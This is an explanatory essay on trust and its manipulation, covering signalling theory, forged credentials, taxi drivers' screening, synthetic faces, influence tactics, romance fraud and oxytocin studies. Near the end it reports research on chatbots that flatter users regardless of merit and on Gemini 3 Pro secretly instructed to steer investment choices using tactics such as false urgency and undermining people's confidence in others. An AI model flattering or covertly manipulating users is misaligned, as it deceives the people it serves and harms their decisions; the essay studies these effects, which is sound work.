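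The primary problem of trust, as Bacharach and Gambetta call it, is whether the stranger will look after the bag. Reading her clothes helps, but it creates the secondary problem of whether the clothes are a genuine sign, since a thief can buy the same ones. Bacharach and Gambetta call someone who displays the sign of a property he lacks a mimic. Hiding a bad sign is also mimicry, so an adviser who leaves a fraud conviction off his CV is mimicking someone with a clean record.

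The secondary problem, whether the signs of trustworthiness are genuine, remains even when the other person has earned trust over many years. The sociologist James Coleman discussed a manager at the London merchant bank Hambros who took a call from a Norwegian shipowner. The shipowner needed £200,000 within half an hour to avoid losing a large profit on a ship held up in Amsterdam. The manager had the money paid at once. A startled trainee asked how he could be sure who was calling, since voices are easy to imitate. The manager had excellent reasons to trust the shipowner, but they justified the payment only if the caller was the shipowner.

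### When a sign separates honest people from impostors

Bacharach and Gambetta took their answer from signalling theory, a branch of game theory. A sign separates honest from dishonest people perfectly when two conditions hold:

- showing it costs an honest person less than he gains by being trusted
- showing it costs a dishonest person more than he gains by being trusted

All honest people, and only they, then have a motive to show the sign. A used-car dealer can offer a three-year guarantee cheaply if his cars are sound, but he cannot afford to if he knows they will break down.

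Under the two conditions, a sign that costs everyone the same can attract dishonest people and deter honest ones when dishonesty pays better. Suppose Ben charges Ana 1% a year, so that her $50,000 would bring him about $10,000 in fees over twenty years. A thief would gain the whole $50,000. If Ben could impress her only by spending $20,000 on a grand office, a thief would still profit, but an honest adviser would lose money.

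A record of good performance is evidence of trustworthiness because an able and honest adviser can supply one much more easily than a swindler can. The honest adviser already has one and only needs to send it, while the swindler must bribe an auditor or spend ten years managing money well. A swindler would have little reason to do ten years of good work to steal $50,000, but might do it to steal $50 million, so a record that is good enough evidence for a small account may not be good enough for a pension fund.

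The common name "costly signalling" is misleading because honest people may give up almost nothing to show a reliable sign. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, a paper in *BMC Biology*, makes a similar correction to the biological version of the theory. A sign's reliability depends on how its costs and benefits differ between honest and dishonest signallers, so a high cost alone doesn't show that the sign is genuine.

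A signal that costs everyone the same can still distinguish trustworthy people from untrustworthy ones if they differ in how long they expect the relationship to last. The legal scholar Eric Posner proposed this idea, and Przepiorka and Diekmann modelled it as a game in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness* (2013). Suppose an adviser gains 10 each time he honours a client's trust and 30 if he cheats her, after which she leaves. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, he can expect 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 from staying honest, so he won't cheat. If the chance is only 50%, he can expect 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20, so he takes the 30. A signal that costs 50 is therefore worth sending only for the adviser who expects the longer relationship.

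Przepiorka and Diekmann ran the game in laboratories in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland. Most of their predictions held in all three countries, but the main one failed, because giving people a chance to signal did not raise the overall level of trust and under some conditions lowered it. They think this happened because many players who stood to gain by cheating chose not to. In an earlier experiment by Bolle and Kaehler, players could prove their honesty with a gift that cost more than a cheat could win back, and the results were fairly close to the theory's predictions. Demanding proof of honesty seems most useful where people would otherwise refuse to trust at all, and it can do harm where most people would have behaved well anyway.

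### What imitation does to the odds

Few real signs perfectly separate honest people from dishonest ones, so Ana needs to know how much an imperfect sign should change her mind. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 advisers are honest and 400 are thieves, ignoring how well they invest. If 90% of the honest advisers and 10% of the thieves can show an impressive record, then 540 honest advisers and 40 thieves have one. Of these 580 advisers, 540 (93%) are honest.

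This is an application of Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence:

P(honest | record) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.93

Now suppose forgery becomes easy and 80% of the thieves show a record. The 540 honest advisers still have one, but so do 320 thieves, and the probability that an adviser with a record is honest falls to 540/860, or about 63%. The record is then almost worthless as evidence, since Ana would have put the probability at 60% without it.

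| | Before forgery is cheap | After forgery is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advisers with a record | 540 | 540 |
| Thieves with a record | 40 | 320 |
| Chance that an adviser with a record is honest | 93% | 63% |
| Chance that an adviser without a record is honest | 14% | 43% |

Whether 63% is enough depends on how much Ana could gain or lose. If an honest adviser would make her $10,000 better off and a thief would take $50,000 from her, hiring an adviser is a good bet only if the chance that he is honest exceeds 50/60, or about 83%. She should therefore hire an adviser with a record before forgeries become common, but not afterwards. The 540 honest advisers then lose her business even though their records are genuine. If Ana hasn't noticed that forgeries have become common, she will go on treating a 63% chance as if it were 93%.

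The sign must also be more reliable where dishonest people are more common. If only 200 of the 1,000 advisers were honest, and 90% of honest advisers and 10% of thieves showed the original record, an adviser who showed it would have only a 69% chance of being honest.

Combining signs can help a lot. Ana is again choosing among 600 honest advisers and 400 thieves. If she finds a second sign as reliable as the first was before forgery became easy, and thieves who fake one are no more likely to fake the other, the chance that her adviser is honest rises to 99%. Two signs that 80% of thieves can imitate would raise it only to about 65%. A second sign adds even less if it comes from the same source. Someone who forges an auditor's letter can also forge a second page praising his character, so Ana would be mistaken to count the two pages as separate evidence.

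### How taxi drivers judge strangers

Taxi drivers in dangerous cities make judgements like Ana's many times a day, usually within seconds. American taxi drivers were sixty times as likely as the average worker to be murdered at work, according to a 1996 federal report. In *Streetwise* (2005), Gambetta and Hamill studied how drivers decided whom to pick up in Belfast, where they feared sectarian gunmen posing as passengers, and in New York, where they feared robbers. They interviewed about 45 drivers in Belfast and 63 in New York, rode along with some of them, and talked to passengers. In Belfast they also interviewed three robbers and ten people who had run off without paying.

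Gambetta and Hamill found that drivers looked for signs that safe passengers tended to have and that a criminal would find hard to copy, though the drivers often said they went by gut feeling. A smile, a business suit or a skullcap did not reassure them by itself, since anyone can put one on. A suit was more convincing at a business address, and a skullcap outside a synagogue.

Drivers also needed local knowledge to judge the signs. In his review of the book, Möllering (2006) highlights two surprising examples. Belfast drivers were suspicious of people who were *not* drunk on a Saturday night, and teenage girls were among the passengers New York drivers dreaded most. In general, drivers preferred older people to younger ones, women to men, and people who phoned for a taxi to those who hailed one. They also preferred white passengers to black ones and, in Belfast, passengers of their own religion.

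Those last preferences show how judging people by signs can be unfair to honest people. A young black man in New York who only wanted to get home might have no way of proving it before the taxi drove past. Drivers who refused such passengers never found out how many would have paid and caused no trouble, so they could not learn from experience that a fear was mistaken. Some beliefs had no basis, such as the idea, common in Northern Ireland, that Catholics' eyes are set closer together.

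The study is more useful as a description than as a test of signalling theory, and Gambetta and Hamill admit that such interviews can't properly test their hypotheses. Möllering notes that the sociologist James Henslin, who had worked as a taxi driver in St. Louis, reported in 1968 that drivers there judged passengers by age, sex, neighbourhood and sobriety, among other things. Henslin explained this without signalling theory. Drivers' preferences therefore fit the theory but don't show that it is the only good explanation.

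Möllering's deeper objection is that trust lies in a leap beyond the evidence, and that screening passengers is only a way of managing risk. Even a cluster of good signs leaves some doubt, yet drivers regularly stop and open the door, and some told the researchers that they had to shut certain dangers out of their minds. If Möllering is right, signalling theory describes how people prepare to trust, but not trust itself. That would matter for a definition of trust, but Ana would still have good reason to check the letter, because checking would reduce the leap she has to make.

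### Trust in faces

People readily treat a face as a sign of character. In *First impressions* (2006), Willis and Todorov ran five experiments to find out how long this takes. They showed people unfamiliar faces, some for only a tenth of a second, and asked them to judge a trait such as trustworthiness, competence or aggressiveness. Judgements made after a tenth of a second agreed closely with those of people who had no time limit, and more time did not significantly improve the agreement.

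The experiments measured whether people's quick impressions matched other people's unhurried ones, not whether the people in the photographs could be trusted. Later research on that question is discouraging. In 2022 Bastian Jaeger and colleagues showed students photographs of strangers and asked them to decide, with money at stake, whether to trust them. The students' decisions bore no relation to how the strangers had behaved in an earlier trust game. A second study, which asked students to predict the strangers' behaviour, had the same result.

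Other researchers have found that people judge trustworthiness from faces with a little accuracy. In a meta-analysis also from 2022, Yong Zhi Foo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people look and how trustworthy they are. This accounts for about 2% of the differences in trustworthiness between people, and Foo and colleagues thought it unlikely to be of practical use. Ana would do better to ignore Ben's face and read his accounts. Todorov told the podcast Science Update that objective information can override a snap judgement, but that people often have no chance to collect any.

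Until recently, a photograph of a face was good evidence that the person existed. In 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid tested whether people could distinguish photographs of real people from faces generated by StyleGAN2, an early image generator. Their 315 participants classified 48% of the faces correctly, about the same as guessing. Another group, who received some training and feedback after each answer, reached 59%. A third group rated the faces for trustworthiness from one to seven and gave the synthetic ones a slightly higher average, 4.82 against 4.48. Nightingale and Farid suggested that this was because synthetic faces look more like average faces, which people tend to trust more.

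Later studies have mostly confirmed that people cannot reliably distinguish synthetic faces from real ones by sight. Elizabeth Miller and colleagues reported in 2023 that participants judged synthetic white faces to be human 66% of the time and photographs of real white people 51% of the time. The participants who made the most mistakes tended to be the most confident. In 2025 Katie Gray and colleagues found that about five minutes of training on common flaws in synthetic faces raised ordinary participants' detection rate from 31% to 51%. Learning the flaws of one program's faces may be little help in detecting those made by another.

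The slightly higher trust ratings seem less worrying than the failure to tell real faces from synthetic ones, because a trustworthy-looking face was weak evidence of character even when it was real. But a client who sees an adviser's photograph on a website assumes there is someone she could find and sue, and a synthetic photograph can make her believe that when there isn't.

### What an impostor would have to do

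The practical rule is to ask what a dishonest person would have to do to produce a given sign. LABSS's *Signalling theory*, a short introduction by an Italian research group, gives a strict version, which is to believe only actions that a would-be faker could not take. Ana can apply the rule by finding the auditor's telephone number in a public register and asking whether the firm sent the letter. Ben can print a letterhead on his own, but he would need an accomplice to answer the auditor's telephone. The call would take Ana ten minutes, and swindlers invent deadlines partly to discourage such checks.

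If Ana followed the strict version exactly, she would trust almost nobody, because some faker could produce almost any sign. She would also exclude many people who deserve her trust. The gifted beginner has no ten-year record for the auditor to confirm, and a thief may lack one for the same reason. Even a genuine sign doesn't guarantee the quality it is supposed to show, since the adviser whose ten good years were luck would pass every check on the document.

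The rule also leaves open whether the person showing the sign is behaving honestly. If faking a sign is wrong, the reason can't always be that it makes the sign less reliable for everyone else. The thieves' forgeries brought the figure down from 93% to 63%, but forgeries by honest beginners could make the record a slightly better sign of honest intentions. If the 60 honest advisers without a record all forged one while only 40 thieves had one, 600 of the 640 advisers with a record would be honest, or 94%.

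They would still be dishonest. The beginner really is able and well-meaning, but he is mimicking someone with ten years of results.

Someone who displays a true sign has not cheated in this way, even if he thinks hard about how to display it. Gambetta and Hamill expected honest passengers to learn to wait at well-lit corners, or to carry a leather jacket over one arm to show that it hid no weapon. These passengers want the driver to believe something true, and they help him see it. An adviser who puts his genuine results on the first page of his brochure does the same.

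The black writer Lawrence Otis Graham bought the *Wall Street Journal* and waved it at passing taxis to get them to stop. This case is harder, because a robber could buy the same newspaper, so it gave drivers almost no evidence of his intentions. But he made no false claim about himself, and he was trying to correct a false belief that drivers had no good reason to hold. It seems unfair to call that faking. A forged pass from a respectable employer would be different, even if the passenger were equally harmless, because the driver would be trusting him for a job he didn't have.

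True signs can also deceive when someone chooses which ones to show. Suppose an adviser starts 1,024 small funds, picks their investments at random, and after ten years shows clients only the one that beat the market every year. An auditor could confirm every figure, but clients would take the record as evidence of how the adviser has done, when it shows only how his luckiest fund did. To present it honestly, he would have to tell them about the other 1,023.

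## Recognising exploited biases and emotional pressure

In case C, Ben sends Ana gifts, praises her judgement and hurries her, and she comes to trust him even though he shows her nothing that bears on his skill or honesty. By contrast, an adviser who shows clients only his luckiest fund still has to show them a record.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini learned about persuasion methods by working among people who use them, such as salespeople and fund-raisers. He reasoned that they keep the methods that win agreement and drop the rest, so watching them shows what works. In Scientific American (2001), he named six tendencies behind these methods: people return favours, stay consistent with what they have already done, copy others, agree to requests from people they like, defer to authority, and want what is scarce.

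These tendencies usually serve people well, since a neighbour who does favours is often a good neighbour. Most experiments on them measure compliance, meaning whether people grant a request. People can grant a request without trusting the person who makes it, just as they can hand over money in a trust game without trusting the other player. Only a few researchers have measured trust itself.

### Gifts and concessions

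In a 1971 experiment by Dennis Regan, male students each took part in a supposed study of art with an accomplice posing as another participant. During a break, the accomplice brought some students a free Coke. He later asked each student to buy raffle tickets, and those who had received a Coke bought about twice as many as those who had received nothing. Some students had also overheard the accomplice being rude on the telephone, but this made little difference to their purchases. Regan concluded that the students were returning a favour, whether or not they liked the accomplice.

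If that is right, Ben's gifts could get Ana's signature without making her trust him. The sense of debt may also be short-lived. In 1997, Jerry Burger and colleagues found that a similar favour made people more likely to comply with a request five minutes later, but not a week later.

A concession can create the same sense of debt as a gift. In 1975 Cialdini and colleagues asked students to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over at least two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for one afternoon, and half agreed. Only 17% agreed when the zoo trip was the only request. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment with 410 people on the Cologne campus and found almost the same pattern. They report the results in *Does social psychology persist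 over half a century?* and in SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*.

Across many experiments, the average effect is much smaller. The meta-analysis *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* gives a correlation of 0.14 between using the technique and getting people to say yes, and 0.08 between using it and getting them to act. If half the people asked say yes, a correlation of 0.14 means that about 57% say yes when the technique is used and 43% when it isn't. If half of them act, a correlation of 0.08 means that about 54% act when it is used and 46% when it isn't.

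### Flattery and mimicry

Flattery is more directly connected to trust. On Baier's account, Ana trusts Ben if she counts on his goodwill. Praise looks like a sign of goodwill, but a poor one, because a thief can praise her as easily as an honest adviser can.

People often respond to flattery even when they recognise it. In a 1978 experiment by David Drachman and colleagues, men heard comments about themselves from someone who needed a favour from them. They liked him best when he only praised them, even though they knew he wanted something and even when the praise was inaccurate. Randall Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis of 69 studies also found that ingratiation generally works, though less well when the motive is obvious. Dolinski's book, which reviews the evidence for influence techniques one by one, counts even using a person's name among those that appeal to the ego.

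In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots, some of which took the user's side whatever the user had done. Across two experiments with 1,604 participants, people trusted the flattering chatbots more and were more willing to use them again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. The flattering chatbots' agreement was not evidence of the quality of their advice, since they would have agreed in any case.

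The evidence on mimicry is less consistent. In 2008 William Maddux and colleagues had business students negotiate the sale of a petrol station, and told some of the buyers to subtly copy the seller's mannerisms. Ten of the fifteen pairs with a mimicking buyer reached a deal, compared with two of the sixteen other pairs, and the sellers trusted the mimics more. The differences were large, but the sample was small. In 2016 Joanne Hale and Antonia Hamilton tested mimicry in virtual reality, where a computer could copy each participant's movements exactly. In their first study, participants felt slightly more rapport with characters who mimicked them, but a preregistered second study found no effect on rapport or trust. A client who notices her adviser copying her posture probably has little to fear from it.

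### Small commitments that grow

The foot-in-the-door technique uses a small request to make people more likely to agree to a larger one. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in California and asked whether a team of men could spend two hours in their homes listing all their household products. Of those who heard only this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days earlier. In a second experiment, 17% of householders agreed to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in the front garden, but 76% did so if they had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject.

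Later researchers have confirmed the effect but found it much weaker. The 1984 meta-analysis *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found a correlation of only 0.17, even in the best conditions, and concluded that the request must be prosocial, such as helping a charity. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) found a moderate effect of 0.44 standard deviations for prosocial requests. Three experiments on recruiting blood donors found no effect, although giving blood is highly prosocial.

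*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication of Freedman and Fraser's original study in Poland and Ukraine. The technique worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. No later study has matched the size of the original effect.

Researchers also disagree about why the technique works. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, identifies several processes, including a wish to be consistent and people's tendency to infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. Some processes work against the person asking, because people resent pressure. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, found that the technique raised compliance if a different person made the second request or if two days passed between requests, but backfired when the same person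 asked for more straight away.

Trust is most likely to arise when people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. If Ana has already lent a man $200, she may conclude that she trusts him, which makes a loan of $2,000 seem less strange. If he repays the $200 on time, she also has some evidence that he is trustworthy, but it is weak, because a thief who hopes to steal $50,000 can easily afford to repay $200.

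### Urgency, isolation and self-doubt

Gifts and flattery make a manipulator more attractive, whereas the remaining tactics mainly keep the target from discovering that the manipulator is dishonest. False urgency leaves the target no time to check. In experiments published by Ravi Dhar and Stephen Nowlis in 1999, people under time pressure were less likely to put off a difficult choice. Sellers also use deadlines and shortages to make goods seem more desirable. Belinda Barton and colleagues combined 131 studies in 2022 and found that claims of scarcity generally raise people's stated intention to buy, though this is weaker evidence than actual purchases.

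A real deadline can hurry people as much as a false one, so hurry alone doesn't show manipulation. Ana can ask Ben why the fund closes on Friday and what would happen if she invested the following week. In a 2019 survey of about 11,000 shopping websites, Arunesh Mathur and colleagues found well over a hundred with deceptive countdown timers, some of which restarted after reaching zero.

Isolation removes the people who might tell Ana that something is wrong. Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s suggest how much one such person can matter. Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of his accomplices had all given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the group about a third of the time. When one accomplice gave the right answer, they went along with the group only about a quarter as often. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the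 basic experiment in Switzerland in 2023 and found a similar error rate, 33%.

Research on fraud suggests something similar, although judging an adviser is very different from judging lines. In a 2019 survey of 1,408 people who had reported scams to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, those who lost money were more likely to have had nobody to discuss the offer with. This doesn't show that isolation caused the losses, since people who are short of money or recently widowed may be both lonelier and easier to deceive.

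Gaslighting, or making someone doubt her own judgement, isolates her in another way, because she stops relying on it. Staging a long campaign of gaslighting would be unethical, so the nearest experiments are short. In 1996 Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel had students type letters on a computer and warned them not to touch one key. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused them of pressing the key. All were innocent, but 69% signed a confession and 28% seemed to believe it. When they had been typing fast and a false witness said she had seen them press the key, everyone signed and 65% believed it. A smaller Dutch replication in 2003 found that 82% signed.

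The experiment shows that a confident false witness can be enough to make people doubt what they did, though these students lost confidence only in their memory of a few seconds' typing. The evidence on whether months of contradiction can make someone distrust her judgement in general comes mainly from victims' own accounts. If Ana had a written note of what Ben promised, she would be harder to talk out of it than if she relied on memory.

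### A romance fraud from first message to last payment

Fraudsters rarely rely on one tactic. The psychologist Monica Whitty interviewed 20 people targeted by romance fraudsters and in 2013 proposed a model of how such frauds unfold. In the first two stages, a person with a strong wish for an ideal partner comes across a profile that seems to offer one. Suppose Ana joins a dating site, hoping for a serious relationship, and finds the profile of Mark, a widowed engineer with kind eyes and a contract overseas.

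The third stage is grooming. Mark soon moves the conversation from the dating site to a private messaging service, where no moderator will notice him. He writes to Ana every morning and every night for weeks, remembers what she tells him, and declares his love early. He may ask her to keep the relationship private, saying her friends would not understand. Ana knows that somebody is writing to her, but she has no evidence that he is an engineer called Mark.

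The fourth stage is the sting. Some fraudsters begin with a small request, such as a phone or a modest loan, and ask for more once the victim has complied. Others ask for a huge sum and settle for less when the victim refuses. Many invent a crisis, such as a hospital bill that the fraudster must pay today. These are requests for help, and the experimental evidence is strongest for prosocial requests of this kind.

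In the fifth stage, the fraud continues through one crisis after another. Victims often feel that one more payment will bring the person to them, which Whitty compares to a gambler's near-win. In a further stage, sexual exploitation, the fraudster persuades some victims to undress on camera and may then blackmail them. In the last stage, another fraudster, or the same one under a new name, cheats the victim again, for example by posing as a police officer who can recover the lost money for a fee.

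In a common variant, Mark never asks for money for himself. He mentions that he does well from cryptocurrency and offers to show Ana how. She puts $500 into a trading site that he controls, watches it grow to $700 on the screen and withdraws $100 without trouble. The withdrawal seems like the kind of check a careful person would make, so she invests the rest of her $50,000. When she tries to withdraw it, the site requires her to pay a "tax" first. Financial experience doesn't always protect people from such schemes. Shan Hanes, the head of a small bank in Kansas, embezzled $47 million in 2023 to put into a fraudulent cryptocurrency scheme, and the bank failed.

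The FBI's complaint centre received reports of about $6.6 billion in losses to investment fraud in 2024, and $672 million to romance and confidence fraud. Most of the reports came from people in the United States, and many victims never report their losses. The split between the two categories is also unreliable, since a fraud like Mark's could be counted in either.

Whitty's model describes what happens in frauds, but 20 interviews cannot show which tactic persuaded the victims, or how many people received the same messages and stopped replying. The early stages also resemble ordinary courtship, since honest people in love write every day and declare their love too soon. Stronger warning signs are that Mark always has an excuse not to meet, discourages her from talking to her friends, and has crises that always require money.

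### Nudges and unavoidable framing

Many legitimate institutions also use the biases that fraudsters exploit. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein coined the term "nudge" for changing how a choice is presented to steer people without forbidding any option or significantly changing their incentives. A cafeteria manager nudges customers by putting fruit at eye level. A surgeon nudges patients if she says "90% survive" instead of "10% die" to make them more likely to agree to an operation.

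The way options are described can change which one people choose. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery carried the greater immediate risk of death. 18% chose radiation when told how many patients survived, compared with 44% when the same figures were presented as deaths. Most nudges have much smaller effects. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos reported in 2022 that nudges in academic journals raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while those run at scale by two American government units raised it by 1.4 points.

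Defenders of nudges argue that the surgeon has to put the figures one way or the other, and the manager has to put something at eye level. If some influence is inevitable, they say, choosing it deliberately is not manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an analogy. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway carriage so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Jones could not avoid bumping into people, but that does not excuse bumping his rival out on purpose.

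The analogy defeats the argument from inevitability, but it doesn't show that deliberate framing is wrong. Jones's bump is wrong because of what it does to his rival, and a passenger who deliberately bumped someone out of the way of a falling suitcase would have done nothing wrong. We still need to know whether the surgeon's choice of words is more like Jones's bump or the passenger's.

The philosopher Neil Levy offers a more ambitious defence in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), arguing that many nudges work by giving people reasons. When a surgeon says that 90% survive, patients may take her to be recommending the operation, and a surgeon's recommendation is a good reason to have it. Experiments reported by Craig McKenzie and colleagues in 2006 support this, since people took a default option, such as automatic enrolment in a pension plan, as a sign of what the policy-makers recommended.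 On this view, patients who act on the surgeon's hint are reasoning well, so she has not bypassed their reason.

Levy's argument is convincing for a surgeon who believes in the operation and whose patients have grounds to trust her. It is less convincing if she is paid for each operation and chooses her words for that reason. Her patients would still hear a recommendation, but they could no longer learn from it what she thinks is best for them. By the test of carelessness about reasons, she would be manipulating them, even though an honest surgeon could use the same sentence innocently.

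The argument is also limited, because a recommendation gives Ana a reason only if she already has some ground to trust the person who makes it. If Ben pre-ticks the box that gives him full control of her savings, she may read this as an expert's recommendation, but it is no evidence that he is honest, so a nudge of this kind can't earn him trust he doesn't already have.

### Misleading explanations and manipulative chatbots

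A person can also use accurate statements to win trust for a machine. In 2020 Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani built a computer model that advised on bail and relied on race and gender, which their participants considered unacceptable. The participants, who had legal training, saw only an explanation of how the model reached its decisions. Some explanations mentioned race and gender. Others predicted the model's decisions almost as well but mentioned only acceptable facts that correlated with race and gender. Participants who saw the second kind were nearly ten times as likely to trust the model.

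The experiment is old for the field, and the model was far simpler than current systems, but the trick does not depend on the technology. An explanation can match what a system does without revealing why the system does it. Ben could similarly tell Ana that his past recommendations "match the needs of cautious investors", which might be true even if he chose every one for its commission.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot's attempts to influence people in conversation. They recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India to consider a question about public policy, investment or health supplements. In the investment task, participants divided a hypothetical $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one. Then a third of them read cards that favoured one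 fund, while the others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one fund. They instructed it to use manipulative tactics with half of the chatbot group, and not to deceive people or make things up with the other half. Afterwards everyone divided the money again.

Among people who had started out on the other side, these shares switched to the side that the cards or the chatbot favoured:

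| | Cards | Chatbot told not to deceive | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Participants in the investment task also believed they could keep a small bonus of real money or stake it on their chosen strategy. Of those who had read the cards, 52% staked some of it, compared with 60% and 62% of those who had talked to the two versions of the chatbot.

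Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check every chatbot reply in the public policy task for eight manipulative tactics, including false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It flagged at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. These figures are rough, because the checking model classified about 95% of clear examples correctly but only 57% of difficult ones. The chatbot instructed to manipulate used far more of these tactics but changed people's minds about policy hardly more often than the one without those instructions.

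This makes it hard to say how much of the chatbot's success was due to manipulation. In the investment task, both versions were much more effective than the cards, perhaps because people could ask questions and learn how the funds worked. Akbulut and colleagues call this effect persuasive, but they use the word for any influence on beliefs or behaviour, including manipulation. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

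Participants were less likely to shift in the direction the chatbot was pushing in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. The second finding is consistent with how swindlers turn victims against their friends. But the correlations are exploratory, and the chatbot may have used guilt and fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

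Participants in the investment task rated how far they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. The average was 3.8 out of 5 for both versions of the chatbot, although both were secretly promoting a fund and neither had instructions to look after participants' interests. It is unclear how much the chatbot's tactics contributed to this trust, because no group talked to a chatbot without a hidden goal.

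### Calling a choice manipulated because one dislikes it

Someone who has learned to recognise these tactics may start to see them everywhere. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), Akerlof and Shiller argue that free markets reward sellers for exploiting people's weaknesses, and they cite as evidence the many purchases that, in their view, nobody could really want. One of their examples is Cinnabon, which sells 880-calorie cinnamon rolls in places like airports and shopping centres. The smell is there to attract customers, but a traveller who buys a roll may know roughly what is in it and want it anyway.

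Skwire's complaint that such criticism shows contempt for poorer people's decisions is strongest when critics infer manipulation from a bad result. A bad result may be a reason to look for manipulation, but it can't prove there was any. If critics treat a choice as evidence of manipulation merely because they would not have made it, the people they hope to protect can no longer make an unusual choice and be taken seriously.

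Someone judging persuasion can guard against this by imagining that the same conduct had led to a choice they approve of. Suppose Ana's brother thinks she should have bought a cheap index fund. He hears that Ben took her to lunch twice and concludes that Ben manipulated her. If he would not have minded an index fund seller taking her to lunch twice, his real objection is to the investment. The false deadline is different, because Ben's claim about Friday would have been a lie however good the fund was.

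Critics can also overestimate how well these tactics work. The philosopher Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates its audience, and Michael Phillips concluded from a large body of evidence in 1997 that critics greatly exaggerate its power over consumers. Experiments on compliance support similar caution. In the 1984 review of the foot-in-the-door technique, the correlation was 0.17, which means that about 58 people in 100 would agree to a request with the technique and 42 without it. If the small first request puts nobody off, roughly seven in ten of those who agree after it would have agreed anyway.

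So Ben may have tried to manipulate Ana even if that isn't why she trusts him. His lie about the deadline is wrong either way, but her trust is manipulated only if his tactics helped produce it. A judge would want to know whether she had already chosen Ben before the gifts began, whether she had seen any figures by then, and whether she cancelled a meeting with another adviser when she heard about the Friday deadline.

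## What drugs do to trust in experiments

No known drug produces trust as reliably as the one Ben slips into Ana's coffee. The closest candidate is oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in childbirth and breastfeeding. It became famous in 2005, when researchers reported that a nasal spray of it made men more willing to hand money to strangers. Most attempts to repeat the result failed, and Ernst Fehr, the economist who led the original team, later helped show that the effect does not hold for people in general. In 2026, he and his colleagues published evidence for a narrower effect in men who trust little.

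### How the trust game works

Most of this research uses the trust game, which Francesca and George played in Nickel's example. In the 2005 version, an investor and a trustee, anonymous to each other, each start with 12 units of money. The investor can send the trustee 0, 4, 8 or 12 units, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. The trustee then returns as much or as little as he likes. If she sends *s* and he returns *r*, she ends up with 12 − *s* + *r* and he ends up with 12 + 3*s* − *r*.

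| Investor sends | If the trustee splits the total equally | If the trustee returns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 each (he has nothing to return) | 12 each |
| 4 | 16 each | Investor 8, trustee 24 |
| 8 | 20 each | Investor 4, trustee 36 |
| 12 | 24 each | Investor 0, trustee 48 |

A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, and an investor who expects this sends nothing. Real investors and trustees are usually more generous.

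Investors in trust games also send money for reasons other than trust, as *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) explains. In one experiment it reviews, James Cox had some investors play the usual game and others play a version in which the recipient could not return any money. Investors sent an average of $5.97 in the usual game and $3.63 in the other version, so up to three-fifths of what they sent in the usual game may have been generosity.

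Trusting a person also differs from taking a bet. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser let people choose between a sure 10 units and a gamble that paid either 15 or 8. Someone who cares only about the average payoff should gamble once the chance of getting 15 exceeds 2/7, about 29%. People demanded a higher chance of the 15 when another player decided the outcome than when a lottery did. Bohnet and Zeckhauser called this betrayal aversion, and it fits Baier's account of trust.

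A drug could therefore make Ana send more money without making her trust anyone more. It might only make her less cautious, and she would also bet more on a roulette wheel. Or it might take away her capacity to decide, and she would send the money without understanding that she could lose it. Researchers can check for reduced caution by adding a lottery with the same odds as the game. They can check for lost capacity by asking players to work out some payoffs before they start.

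### The 2005 experiment

In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues gave male students in Zurich a nasal spray of either oxytocin or a placebo, and neither the students nor the experimenters knew which. Those acting as investors then played four rounds, each with a different trustee, without learning the results between rounds. A separate group of students made the same choices in a lottery whose odds matched the trustees' actual decisions.

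| | Oxytocin | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent to a trustee | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| Investors who sent the full 12 every time | 13 of 29 | 6 of 29 |
| Average amount staked on the lottery | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Oxytocin made no difference in the lottery, so it had apparently not made the students bolder in general. It had not confused them either, since all but one could work out the payoffs in practice examples. Trustees who took oxytocin returned no more than other trustees, which suggests it had not simply made everyone kinder.

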